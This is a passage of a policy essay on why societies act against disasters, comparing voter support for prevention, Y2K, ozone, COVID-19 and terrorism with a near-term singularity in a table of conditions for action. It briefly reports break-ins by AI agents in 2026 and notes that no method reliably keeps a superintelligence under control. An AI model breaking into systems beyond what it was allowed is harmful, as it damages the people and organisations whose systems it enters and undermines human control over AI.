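*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters care only about disaster relief. In its surveys, 69% of American respondents preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's summary, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most respondents wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. They were not a random sample, and their answers did not commit them to paying those taxes, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures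 on disaster prevention pass as often as other measures.

Both findings can be right, because voters cannot reward a project they have never heard of. News programmes show helicopters after a flood but seldom a levee that held. Healy and Malhotra found that even relief won votes only when it went to individuals, not when it paid for work such as clearing debris. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found a similar pattern in local politics, where prevention plans protected municipal budgets but did not help mayors win re-election.

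AI fits this account well, since the public supports controlling it but few people vote on the issue, and a senator who funds successful safety research cannot show voters the catastrophe it prevented. So the evidence on disasters supports explaining inaction by politicians' incentives more than by voters' short-sightedness.

A disaster elsewhere can change those incentives for a time. In 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would not protect it.

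In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The questions were different, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it. The city had lost interest before. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government began work on levees that it expected to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

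### Where a singularity fits

The table sets out five conditions that might help a society to act, and adds a near singularity for comparison.

| Case | Fixed date | Known remedy | Visible prior harm | Identified enemy | Private loss for those who fail to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No | From 1941 | No | Germany | Yes, if Germany got the bomb first |
| Year 2000 | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | No | Yes, their own computers would fail |
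| Ozone layer | No | Yes, by the late 1980s | A hole, but few known victims | No | Yes, higher cancer rates and lost trade |
| COVID-19 | No | Crude ones | Yes, at first abroad | No | Yes, within weeks |
| Terrorism | No | Partial ones | Yes | Al-Qaeda | Mainly blame for politicians |
| Near singularity | No | Partial and disputed | Minor incidents | Rivals, which encourages building | Weak, and caution may cost more |

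In every case, people had a remedy they believed in by the time they acted on a large scale, even if it was as crude as closing the shops. Private loss was the next most common condition, though not a universal one. Only one case had a fixed date, so the lack of an agreed date for a singularity cannot explain the inaction by itself. The year-2000 repairs went ahead without an enemy or visible harm, so neither is essential.

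A near-term singularity largely fails to meet the two conditions that seem to matter most for early action, a known remedy and an incentive to use it. Researchers can name useful projects, but nobody has a method that reliably keeps a superintelligence under control. Most of the risk from a careless company falls on everyone else, and a company that takes care may lose its market. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did some visible harm, but they killed nobody.

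These precedents alone would therefore suggest a weak response to AI even from people who believed the warnings. Disbelief may still matter, but the calm could continue without it. Governments could supply some of the missing conditions. A law can set a date, as the EU's law did for its fines, and it can create a private loss by making companies pay for the harm their systems do to others. It cannot supply a remedy as directly, but it can fund the search for one, and that kind of spending is the easiest to justify at present.

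### What the list leaves out

Five chosen cases cannot establish which conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. All five cases also ended in a large response, so the table cannot show how often the same conditions led to no such response. The slow periods within the cases, such as 1939 to 1941 and early 2020, are more informative because the danger was much the same before and after people began to act. Several other things usually changed at once, though, so it is still hard to tell which of them led people to act.

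The list also omits false alarms. In 1976 a new swine flu killed one American soldier, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. A sceptic could fairly cite this vaccination campaign as the precedent for AI.

People forget dangers that never arrived, so anyone who looks for examples of successful foresight will find too few. Many now remember the year-2000 problem as a hoax because so little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, has "Crisis Averted" on its title page. But the outcome alone doesn't show that the repairs averted a crisis, because people who thought them unnecessary had also expected little to go wrong.

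Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug and also had few failures, which suggests that Americans wasted some of the $100 billion they spent. But Italy and Russia relied less on old software and could use corrections that international suppliers had already made. The bug was certainly real. A computer in Sheffield that still had it miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of the chance that their babies would have Down's syndrome.
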